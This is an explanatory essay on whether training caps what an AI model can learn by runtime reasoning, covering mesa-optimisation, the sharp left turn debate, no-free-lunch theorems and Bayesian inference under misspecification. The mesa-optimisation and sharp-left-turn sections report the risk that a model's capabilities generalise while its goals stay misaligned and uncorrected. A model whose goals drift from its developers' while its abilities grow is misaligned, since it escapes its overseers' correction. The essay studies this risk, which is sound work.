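# How far training limits what an AI system can work out by reasoning

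## What does it mean to say that a reasoner is confined to what training gave it?

Developers make an AI system such as a large language model by training a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the network's score on some measure. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the network's error, then adjusts the weights accordingly. A process that sets a model's weights during training is called an outer optimiser. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model, and engineers call them frozen.

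A model with frozen weights can still deliberate, which means generating, comparing and revising candidate answers or explanations at runtime. For example, it may generate an explanation, compare it with the evidence in the question, discard it and generate another. Language models do much of their deliberation in a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model writes and then reads before it answers. Examples or information in the prompt can also change a model's behaviour, which researchers call in-context learning. A model given five sentences in an invented code, each with its translation, may translate a sixth correctly although its weights have not changed.

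Training and deliberation can both improve a system's world model, meaning whatever in the system lets it predict its observations and the effects of its actions. How much deliberation can add is disputed. According to one argument in alignment theory (the field that asks how to make AI systems do what their developers intend), deliberation only selects and combines concepts that training supplied, and weighs them with a bias that also came from training. If so, training limits what a model can come to know.

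### A reasoner with three hypotheses

Suppose a reasoner watches a lamp that flashes red or green once a minute, and tries to predict the next flash. It can consider only three hypotheses: the lamp is always red; the lamp alternates, starting with red; or each flash is random, with red and green equally likely. These three are its hypothesis space, the set of all hypotheses it can represent. Before the first flash, it gives them weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent. These weights are its prior, the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence at hand.

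The lamp flashes red, green, red, green, which rules out "always red". To apply Bayes' rule, the reasoner multiplies the prior weight of each remaining hypothesis by the probability of these four flashes under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. The sequence was certain under alternation, so that hypothesis keeps its weight of 0.30. Under randomness the sequence had a one in sixteen chance, so that hypothesis falls from 0.20 to 0.0125. After rescaling, alternation has a probability of 96 percent and randomness 4 percent.

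The reasoner has learned something about the lamp, and its predictions are much better than they were five minutes ago. But its conclusion depends partly on its prior. If it had started with a 99 percent probability on randomness and 0.1 percent on alternation, the same four flashes would have left alternation below 2 percent.

Now suppose the lamp actually shows green whenever a lift has passed the floor in the last minute, and the first four flashes alternated by coincidence. The fifth flash is green. This rules out alternation, so the reasoner assigns all its probability to randomness, its only remaining hypothesis. It will not think of the lift, however carefully it reviews the evidence, because none of its hypotheses involves a lift.

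### Why alignment theorists ask

Developers can test a model when training ends and train it further if they dislike the results. The model deliberates later, in situations they may not have foreseen. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why training might still favour models that do much of their work at that later stage.

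Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search for a good design took place in a person's head. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. A trained network could be one too, for example if it generated plans, predicted their results and picked the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, after a Greek word for "below", and the process that trained it the base optimiser, which is another name for the outer optimiser. Deliberation is a looser notion than mesa-optimisation, since a model can compare and revise explanations without any explicit objective inside it.

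Some tasks create no pressure for training to produce a model that searches. For example, a handful of simple rules is enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that, and the best programs of the time combined learned rules of thumb with a hand-written search that looked ahead from the current position. According to Hubinger and colleagues, search helps because the outer optimiser (the training process) has to find rules that work in every situation the model might meet, while a search at runtime only has to find a good action for the current one. A model that searches can also adjust to a new situation at once, whereas the outer optimiser can only correct the model after it has acted.

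A small formula makes the trade-off explicit. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates still in play. Suppose that the world holds N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different way of acting, and that the outer optimiser has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a search procedure that will contribute x bits at runtime, and it spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. Each situation then receives

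(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the outer optimiser does best by choosing the x that makes this sum largest. Take, purely for illustration, P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With two kinds of situation the best choice is x = 1, and runtime search contributes one bit out of about 5,000. With a hundred kinds the best choice is x = 50, and search contributes 50 bits out of 125. With a thousand kinds it pays to spend the whole budget on the search procedure, which then delivers 100 bits per situation, whereas direct tuning would have delivered 10. Hubinger and colleagues offer the formula as a toy. It assumes that the cost of building a searcher does not depend on N, and in practice limited computing power puts a cap on x.

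Their second reason is that outer optimisers tend to favour compact solutions. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up much more room than a general method for finding a path, so an outer optimiser with a strong enough preference for short programs might produce a model that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one. Such a model needs less built-in information about its surroundings because it works out the important features when it gets there.

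Real networks may not work so neatly. The forum essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on instincts shaped by years of explicit search but does hardly any search in that second. On this view, runtime search in neural networks is a messy stack of heuristics that improves gradually from one model to the next, and step-by-step text and external memory let a model reason at greater length and complexity than a single pass through the network allows.

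If runtime search adapts at once while training lags behind, an AI might improve its world model faster than gradient descent does. Some alignment theorists base a forecast on this possibility. In their "sharp left turn" scenario, an AI's abilities suddenly extend across many fields, but the methods that kept its goals aligned do not extend with them. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, illustrates the growth in abilities with mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data. Byrnes attributes this sort of progress to generating ideas, selecting good ones, and building on them. He also quotes two theorists who worry about the failure of alignment. Nate Soares expects an AI to master physics or bioengineering without explicit training for its most skilled feats, much as humans reached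 the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that reality corrects a reasoner's false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but does not correct its goals in the same way.

This forecast relies heavily on the human precedent, which not everyone accepts. Hubinger and colleagues use it, with brains as the mesa-optimisers that evolution produced, but they call it an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny. Quintin Pope rejects it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). By his estimate, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in the twenty years evolution takes to make a single step, but for most of the history of life, death erased nearly everything individuals had learned. Once culture could pass on even one ten-thousandth of that learning, it advanced some 100,000 times faster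 than genes did. Pope argues that developers do not train AI systems with this imbalance, so the human case is no evidence that a process inside a model will advance faster than the training that built it. He still thinks rapid progress could come in other ways, such as from AI systems that contribute to AI research or seek out new training data for themselves.

### The argument for a limit

Pope's objection removes one reason for expecting deliberation to outrun training. The argument that training sets a ceiling goes further, and offers a reason why deliberation could not escape from training's limits however fast it ran. It has four steps:

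1. A reasoner can select only hypotheses that it can represent.
2. Training fixed which hypotheses the model can represent, and how much weight each of them has in advance.
3. So deliberation improves the model's world model only within limits that training set.
4. So tests made after training bound what the deployed model can do.

Byrnes applies a version of the argument to language models in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), and says that Bayesian inference can do only as well as its hypothesis space allows.

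Someone can accept the argument and still think that models learn things after training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that information can enter a model through its inputs as well as being built into its weights by the outer optimiser. For example, a model might learn what training rewards from something it reads. A defender of the second premise can grant this and reply that inputs are evidence, and that the weights determine what a model can conclude from evidence. In the lamp example, the flashes came from outside, but the reasoner already had the three hypotheses and their probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent.

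The third step also leaves room for large improvements. The reasoner's confidence in alternation rose from 30 to 96 percent in four flashes, and a reasoner with a million hypotheses instead of three could learn much more. But according to the argument, the reasoner could not end up believing something that was never among its options. The fourth step is a separate claim about what developers can find out by testing, and a person could accept the first three steps and reject it.

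### Three ways to be confined

All of this leans on the word "limits", and the lamp shows that a reasoner can run into limits of different kinds.

The watcher with three hypotheses cannot represent the lift at all. Whether a system can represent something depends on its expressive power, which is what it could compute or represent with suitable weights or inputs and enough steps. In machine learning, the standard measure of the error that results when a hypothesis space leaves out the truth is called approximation error. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines it as the distance between the unknown target function and the closest function in the hypothesis space.

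A better-equipped watcher might fail for another reason. Suppose it receives readings from a sensor in the lift shaft and can state its hypotheses as computer programs, in an alphabet of 30 symbols. One program of 40 characters captures the lift rule exactly. But there are about 10^59 strings of that length, and a watcher that tried them one by one, at a billion per second, would need far longer than the age of the universe. The rule is in the watcher's hypothesis space but is not reachable. A hypothesis is reachable if the particular trained system would find it within a realistic budget. Hubinger and colleagues apply "reachability" to training, where it means how easily an outer optimiser can find a given algorithm. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it can miss an excellent algorithm if similar algorithms all perform badly.

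The corresponding measure in machine learning is optimisation error, the distance between the function that a search procedure found and the best one it could have found with the same data. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) lists it beside approximation error and estimation error, which arises because a learner sees only a limited sample of data. These measures describe training, but they also apply to deliberation if the evidence in the prompt is treated as the training data. A reasoner can then go wrong because it has too little evidence, even if its training was adequate. After four flashes, a watcher that had both alternation and the lift rule in mind, but no view of the lift, could not have told which was right. A larger hypothesis space lowers approximation error but can raise estimation error, because more of the candidate functions will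 fit a small sample by accident.

Reachability comes in degrees, and researchers who study language models often measure it by sampling. They may start with a base model, which has been pretrained on text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards outputs for scoring well. They draw k answers to the same problem and report pass@k, the chance that at least one is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right once in a hundred tries has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in a hundred samples. For a model that is right once in a billion tries, that chance is one in ten million, so the answer is practically out of reach, although the model could still produce it. The measured figure also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best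 performance through prompting, tools, sampling or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

A third kind of watcher has no ready-made hypothesis about lifts and lamps but does have the concepts "lift", "passes", "green" and "whenever", and can put the right rule together from them. Even a watcher without the concept of a lift might reach the rule by thinking of "a heavy box that moves up and down behind the wall". Both are confined in one sense, because every hypothesis they reach is a combination of concepts they already had. The model that solves new mazes is confined in the same way. Its path may be one that nobody has written down, but it consists entirely of left turns, right turns and steps forward.

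A reasoner can be free in one of these senses and confined in another. The watcher with three hypotheses has full reachability, since it checks them all within seconds, but its expressive power is tiny. The watcher that writes programs can express any rule that fits into 40 characters, including rules that no human has thought of, but it will find hardly any of them. It is also confined in the third sense, because all its programs are strings of the same 30 symbols, though everything written in an alphabet is confined in the same way.

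What the four-step argument claims therefore depends on what "represent" means. If a model can represent only hypotheses it already holds in finished form, the first premise rules out the watcher who pieces the lift rule together, and the ceiling is low. If it can represent anything its concepts could in principle combine to express, the first premise is almost trivially true, and the ceiling may be so high that the model runs out of time and computing power long before getting near it.

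## Do the no-free-lunch theorems show that the prior does all the work?

The second premise of the argument gives the prior a large role. In the lamp example, two watchers drew opposite conclusions from the same four flashes because their priors differed. The no-free-lunch theorems, which date from the 1990s, seem to make this point general. They imply that, without assumptions, evidence doesn't help a reasoner with cases it hasn't seen. Someone could conclude from this that a model owes everything it works out at runtime to its training.

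### Eight ways to label three mushrooms

A learner has to say which of three mushrooms are edible and knows nothing about them. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible answers. Each answer is a function because it assigns a label to every input.

| Function | Mushroom 1 | Mushroom 2 | Mushroom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
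| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |

Suppose the learner is told that the first two mushrooms are edible. Only functions 1 and 2 fit, and they disagree about the third mushroom. A learner that expects the third to be edible too is right if function 1 is true, and a learner that expects the run to break is right if function 2 is true. Each of the other three pairs of labels for the first two mushrooms also leaves two functions that disagree about the third. So every possible predictor is right about the third mushroom for exactly four of the eight functions.

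Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labeled, k^(n−m) functions still fit the data, and k^(n−m−1) of those assign any particular label to a given unseen input. In the mushroom example, these numbers are two and one. In the paper's example, a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18, returns whole numbers in the same range, and is known to return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit those three observations, and only one in nineteen returns 0 for 0, as most people would guess.

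Giving the learner feedback as it goes along makes no difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing from the previous days. Each rule is right every day in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every day in the last.

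### The theorems for learning and for search

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result for learning. There is a finite set of inputs, a finite set of labels and an unknown target function f. A learning algorithm receives m labelled examples and produces a guess about the whole function. Wolpert scores the guess only on inputs outside the training set, so a learner gets no credit for remembering. If C is the error on those unseen inputs, the theorem is that the sum

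Σ_f P(C | f, m)

taken over every possible target function, is the same for all learning algorithms. With two labels, the average error is one half.

The result requires that the sum give every target function equal weight and that the labels of unseen inputs have no influence on which examples the learner receives. The scoring rule must also weight all mistakes equally, as it does if each wrong label counts as one error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorem can fail for some other scoring rules.

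The theorems apply even to cross-validation, a common way of choosing between learning algorithms. Researchers hold back part of the data, test each candidate on it and use the one that does best. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which uses the candidate that does worst. Loosely speaking, each method outperforms the other on the same number of target functions.

Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) proved a similar theorem for search, which matters here because a model may deliberate by searching through plans or explanations. A search algorithm picks a point, gets its score, and uses the scores so far to pick the next point. The eight functions can illustrate this theorem too, if they describe which of three boxes hold a coin. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right finds the first coin on the first try in four of the eight arrangements,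 on the second in two, and on the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. Any other order gives the same totals, even if the searcher chooses the second box based on what was in the first.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many points and possible scores, that repeat visits to a point do not count, and that performance depends only on the scores found. Under those conditions, all search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. An algorithm that always climbs towards higher scores is no better at finding a peak than one that always descends, and neither is better than picking points at random.

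Wolpert and Macready also give a formula for what happens when some problems are more likely than others. The probability that algorithm a finds a particular sequence of scores d in m steps is

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) P(f).

The first factor depends on how the algorithm behaves, and P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. An algorithm does well if it scores well on the problems that turn up. Wolpert and Macready describe such an algorithm as "aligned" with those problems. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research have produced algorithms that suit the versions people want to solve. Training a model can be seen as another way to produce such a match.

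### No generalisation without a bias

To do better than chance on unseen cases, a learner has to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias, and it can take forms such as a prior or a restricted hypothesis space. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the need for such a bias as a central insight of machine learning and cite work going back to Tom Mitchell in 1980.

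They think the point holds without any averaging. Every algorithm that turns data into conclusions performs badly in some situation where another algorithm performs well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved a result of this kind in 1963. For any rule that predicts the next item in a sequence of yeses and noes, one can build a sequence in which the next item is always the opposite of the prediction, so the rule is wrong every time. But if a computer can run the rule, a computer can also generate the sequence, so some other algorithm predicts it perfectly.

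Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner with no initial bias cannot pick one up from experience, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18, and survives the day if it returns the number it receives. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportion, only one survivor in nineteen passes a test on a new number on day four, which is no better than chance. Selection helps only if the original population was uneven. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real life did start out uneven, because simple arrangements of molecules compute some functions much more readily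 than others.

### Almost every function is patternless

Critics of the theorems usually object to the average, which gives every function equal weight. Weighting the eight mushroom functions equally amounts to assuming that someone chose each label by tossing a coin. On that assumption the first two labels carry no information about the third, so unsurprisingly nobody can learn from them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a version of this objection. Even if all learning algorithms are equivalent in a universe where learning is impossible, we can conclude little from that about their merits in any other universe.

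In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the objection precise by using Kolmogorov complexity to measure pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. But there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. For twenty bits, the figure is about one in half a million. Averaging equally over all functions therefore means averaging almost entirely over noise.

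Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are different and that neural networks have a bias suited to such data. In one experiment, they turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into an image with one pixel per column, then trained small image-recognition networks on these images. Such networks are designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels belong together, and the tables had no such structure. The networks still predicted well on new rows, and a mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

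Goldblum and colleagues also measured language models' bias toward simplicity directly. They generated number sequences from small arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 (2020) assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did. These results might only reflect GPT-3's training text, so they repeated the exercise, using strings of two symbols, on copies of the older GPT-2 with random weights. The untrained copies also produced simple, repetitive strings far more often than chance, and trained copies did so even more.

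The result for untrained networks weakens the argument's second premise, that training fixed the weight of every hypothesis. Part of the bias came from the network's design and the way its parameters were initialized, before any training. But the experiment tested only a bias towards repetition in short strings, which would help little with reasoning about physics or medicine. Most of what a modern model assumes about the world must still come from its training data.

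### Wolpert's response

Wolpert has never held that all problems are equally likely in the real world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) he calls the equal average a tool for comparing algorithms. He argues that it is not enough to point out that some problems are more likely than others, because the likelier problems might favour either of the algorithms being compared. A learner that expects runs to continue is always right about the third mushroom if functions 1 and 8 each have probability one half, but always wrong if functions 2 and 7 do. Wolpert proves that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged equally over all such priors. To earlier critics who appealed to Kolmogorov complexity, he replies that they have assumed a prior that favours short programs, which is consistent with the theorems.

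Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think the move to priors settles the question, because averaging equally over priors needs as much justification as averaging equally over functions. They think Wolpert has to defend the average before anyone has to refute it. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies making any such assumption about the world.

He does have a point about simplicity, however. The seemingly obvious rule, "return the number you received", fits the three observations of Ebtekar and colleagues, but so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 if the count starts again from 0 after 18. For an input of 0, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9. A preference for small hypothesis spaces cannot choose between them, because each belongs to a family of 361 functions, the first of the form ax + b and the second of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Choosing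 the shortest description does not settle the matter either, because length depends on the language of description. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) says that the choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias.

So the simplicity reply does not justify induction from nothing, but it doesn't need to here, because the argument about training concerns what a model can find out. A model with a suitable bias will make good predictions whether or not anyone can justify the bias. The experiments of Goldblum and colleagues are evidence that neural networks have at least some suitable bias.

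### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that most standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and what statisticians call a model. Here a model is a set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider, sometimes with a prior over them. Bayes' rule, for example, gives no answer until someone supplies a prior. The theorems apply to an algorithm only after the user has fixed the model.

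Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that an algorithm can then be justified relative to the model. If the set of hypotheses contains the truth, then under weak conditions a Bayesian learner with a suitable prior will concentrate its belief around the truth as data accumulate. Choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data is likewise better than choosing the one with the most, provided the set is not too rich. But nobody can supply a guarantee for the set itself. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also holds that a method can be justified relative to a model, though no model has an absolute justification.

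The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes "meta-induction" as a solution. A meta-inductive reasoner watches several methods of prediction and relies most on those with the best record. In the long run it does almost as well as the best method it can observe, whatever the sequence of events. Wolpert accepts that there are real free lunches of this kind, because they come from comparing methods with each other on each sequence, while his theorems average each method's performance separately. But he doubts that they give anyone a reason to prefer one method, and he accuses Schurz of favouring a particular prior. Schurz denies this in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023). The guarantee compares the reasoner only with the methods available to it, so if they are all poor, the reasoner may be poor as well.

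These results fit the third step of the argument quite well. They describe reasoners that do as well as possible with the hypotheses or methods they have. But they don't show how many of these a trained model has.

### What this means for the four-step argument

Gradient descent is a learning algorithm, and so is a model that infers a rule from examples in its prompt. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to both, and averaged over all functions, neither does better than chance. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that training can discover things that deliberation cannot. Nor do they show that deliberation never gets beyond what training supplied. If they did, they would also show that training never gets beyond its data, but trained models routinely answer questions that were not in their training data.

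The theorems show that a learner needs some bias, but the bias does not have to rule out any function. Suppose the mushroom learner assumes that the three mushrooms are probably of one kind, so it gives 40 percent each to functions 1 and 8 and divides the remaining 20 percent equally among the other six. Before it sees any labels, it gives the third mushroom a 50 percent chance of being edible. After it learns that the first two are edible, that chance rises to 92 percent. If the third turns out to be poisonous, the learner switches to function 2, which started with about 3 percent.

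The learner's estimate for the third mushroom was 50 percent when it had the prior but no labels, and also when it had the two labels but no bias. It rose to 92 percent only with both, so it would be odd to credit the prior alone. The learner's hypothesis space also included every possible function, which shows that a learner can need a prior without ruling any function out. Goldblum and colleagues recommend soft biases of this kind, which make simple functions more likely but still allow a wide range of others. The most ambitious proposals spread the prior over all computer programs.

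A prompt can also supply assumptions after training. If it includes the statement that all three mushrooms grew from the same root, that statement provides a good part of the second input that Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe. The weights still determine how the model interprets the statement, but the same weights would have supported a different conclusion if the statement had been different.

The formula for search gives the argument some support. If training matches a model to the problems that developers expect, the theorems don't guarantee that the match will hold for other problems. Researchers have to measure how far it extends. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) starts from the no-free-lunch theorem and proposes a way to do this. The method gives a trained model many small artificial datasets that obey some set of rules, such as Newton's laws for the orbits of planets, and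 examines how the model extends them. If the model has learned the rules, its predictions about new cases should tend to follow them too.

The no-free-lunch theorems concern induction, in which a reasoner goes from some cases to others that they do not settle. Much deliberation is not induction. Suppose a reasoner already knows that a label is "yes" for prime numbers and "no" for all others, and has to label 8,633. More examples would not help, but if it tries enough divisors it will find that 8,633 is 89 × 97, so the label is "no". The theorems do not cover this work. Wolpert and Macready count how many points a search has examined and ignore computing time, and in the theorem for learning, a rule that takes a century to apply is as good as one that takes a second.

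## What happens when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space?

The watcher in the lamp example became certain that the flashes were random because it had no hypothesis about a lift. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s. Their results are the best theoretical support for the third step of the argument, that deliberation improves a world model only within limits set by training. There are several proposed ways around the problem, each with a drawback.

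### Why updating never adds a hypothesis

Written as a formula, Bayes' rule gives a hypothesis h this probability after evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′)

The sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule covers every hypothesis on the reasoner's list. If P(h) is zero, the numerator is zero too, so no evidence can raise the probability of h. A hypothesis missing from the list has no probability to update, because the rule only moves probability among the hypotheses already there. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that for such a reasoner the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

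Even when evidence is uncertain, updating on it requires a set of hypotheses to start from. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) discusses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more or less confident that it is green, blue or violet, without becoming certain of anything. Jeffrey's rule for updating in such cases requires the person to have the three colours in mind already, and it does not explain how they got them.

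### A coin that always alternates

Suppose a source produces heads, tails, heads, tails without end. The reasoner assumes it is watching a coin whose tosses are independent. Its three hypotheses, which it weights equally, are that the chance of heads is 40, 50 or 60 percent.

After 100 tosses, the reasoner has seen 50 heads and 50 tails. The probability of this sequence is 0.5^100 for the fair coin and 0.4^50 × 0.6^50 for each of the others, about an eighth as much. The reasoner's confidence in the fair coin therefore rises from 33 to 79 percent. After 1,000 tosses, the other two hypotheses together have a probability below three in a billion.

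The reasoner's predictions have not improved. A common way to score predictions is logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. A prediction of 50 percent has a loss of one bit, and a correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of zero. The reasoner's loss stays at about one bit per toss forever, although perfect prediction is possible. Considering every possible bias would not help, because no bias makes one toss depend on the last.

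Suppose instead that the reasoner starts with a probability of one in a million on alternation and the rest on the fair coin. Each toss doubles the odds in favour of alternation. The two hypotheses are about equally likely after 20 tosses, and after 30 the reasoner is 99.9 percent sure of alternation. Its total loss never exceeds 20 bits, however long the sequence runs, whereas with a prior of zero it would lose one bit per toss without limit.

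### Where beliefs settle

The fair coin won because it was the closest hypothesis to the truth in relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a source produces outcome x with probability q(x), and a hypothesis gives it probability p(x), the relative entropy is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ_x q(x) log₂ (q(x) / p(x)).

This is the average number of bits lost by predicting with p instead of q. When outcomes depend on earlier ones, statisticians calculate it for long sequences and divide by the length. With the alternating source, it is 1 bit per toss for the fair coin and about 1.03 bits for each of the other two.

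That small difference decides the matter because its effect grows exponentially. Gelman and Shalizi give a formula, which in bits makes the probability of a hypothesis θ after n observations roughly proportional to

P(θ) × 2^(−n(d(θ) − d*)),

where d(θ) is its relative entropy per observation and d* is the lowest value that any available hypothesis achieves. The original result comes from Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. For independent observations and a finite list of hypotheses, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the main conditions: every hypothesis starts with some probability, every relative entropy is finite, and one hypothesis is closer than all the others. Richer hypothesis spaces need further assumptions, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show with examples.

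If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, belief may never settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a reasoner that assumes a coin's chance of heads is either 20 or 80 percent. Suppose the coin is actually fair. If 55 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the reasoner favours 80 percent by odds of 4^10, or about a million to one. If 45 are heads, it favours 20 percent just as strongly. Because both hypotheses are equally wrong, the reasoner will keep switching between them over a long enough run. This particular problem disappears if the reasoner also considers every bias in between.

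Gelman and Shalizi warn that even when the closest hypothesis in this sense clearly wins, it can give wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about and may not make the best predictions. The reasoner also has no reason to suspect a problem, because it assigns zero probability to getting data on which it would fail to find the truth. Some researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference over tasks seen in training. If they are right, a model that learns from its prompt could fail in the same way.

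### Including every computable hypothesis

One remedy for missing hypotheses is to include every hypothesis a computer could use to make predictions. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that does this. In a common version, the weight of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives the short proof that this works. The reasoner's prediction is a weighted average over all hypotheses. If a hypothesis has weight w, the average assigns any sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. Taking logarithms shows that the reasoner loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the hypothesis over the whole sequence. For a weight of one in a million, this gives the earlier limit of 20 bits. For random sources, Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that the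 reasoner's probabilities converge on the true ones and that the expected total error is bounded.

However, no computer can carry out the calculation. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence on which the reasoner lost at least one bit per symbol forever, which contradicts the limit on its losses. The same construction works against any predictor a computer can run, so every such predictor handles some pattern no better than the coin reasoner handled alternation.

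### An agent that never looks

A prior that includes every computable hypothesis may not be enough for a reasoner that has to act. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. The choice among them matters little for prediction, because changing the language adds only a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no such guarantee holds for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

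Leike and Hutter's main example is a "dogmatic prior". For any fixed habit, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, they construct a universal prior that puts most of its weight on a world that seems ordinary while the agent keeps to the habit. Once the agent breaks the habit, that world never gives reward again, an outcome they call hell. As long as the agent presses left, its observations are equally likely whether or not pressing right leads to hell, so they never change how likely it thinks hell is. If it is 99 percent sure of hell, it expects at most about 1 percent of the maximum reward from pressing right. It will keep pressing left as long as it expects more reward from doing so, even if pressing right would give the maximum.

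The truth was in this agent's hypothesis space, but the agent never ran the experiment that would have revealed it. Leike and Hutter point out that extra exploration can ease the problem. They chose the prior to cause this problem, so their proof rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that trained systems are likely to have such priors.

### "None of the above"

A more modest remedy is to reserve some probability for whatever the reasoner has not thought of, which the philosopher Abner Shimony called a catch-all hypothesis in 1970. John Earman and others later discussed the difficulty of updating it. The reasoner needs to know how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, but "something else is going on" makes no definite predictions.

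In the alternating coin example, suppose the reasoner includes a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", that gives heads and tails equal chances on every toss. It makes the same predictions as the fair coin hypothesis, so its probability never rises relative to that hypothesis. For that to happen, the catch-all would have to predict alternation, which means the reasoner would already have the missing hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if someone could calculate a catch-all's predictions, including it would not be a small technical fix, because it would substantially change the probabilities of the other hypotheses.

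de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls against the charge that nobody can sensibly assign them a probability. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, it is reasonable to expect something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can expect today's theories to fail too. De Canson also observes that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. These are good replies, and they show that a reasoner can have grounds to distrust its own list. But the physicist who expects a new theory does not yet know what it will predict.

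### After a new hypothesis arrives

Other philosophers and economists study awareness growth, in which someone starts to consider a possibility they had not considered before. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule called Reverse Bayesianism, and the philosopher Richard Bradley defends a version of it. When a new hypothesis is added, the rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old, mutually exclusive hypotheses the same. If the coin reasoner's probabilities are 80, 10 and 10 percent, and it decides to give the new hypothesis, alternation, 20 percent, the old ones shrink to 64, 8 and 8 percent.

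Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that the rule fails in some cases. For example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He now reasonably considers an affair less likely relative to the possibility that they are just close friends, which changes the ratio between the probabilities of two old hypotheses.

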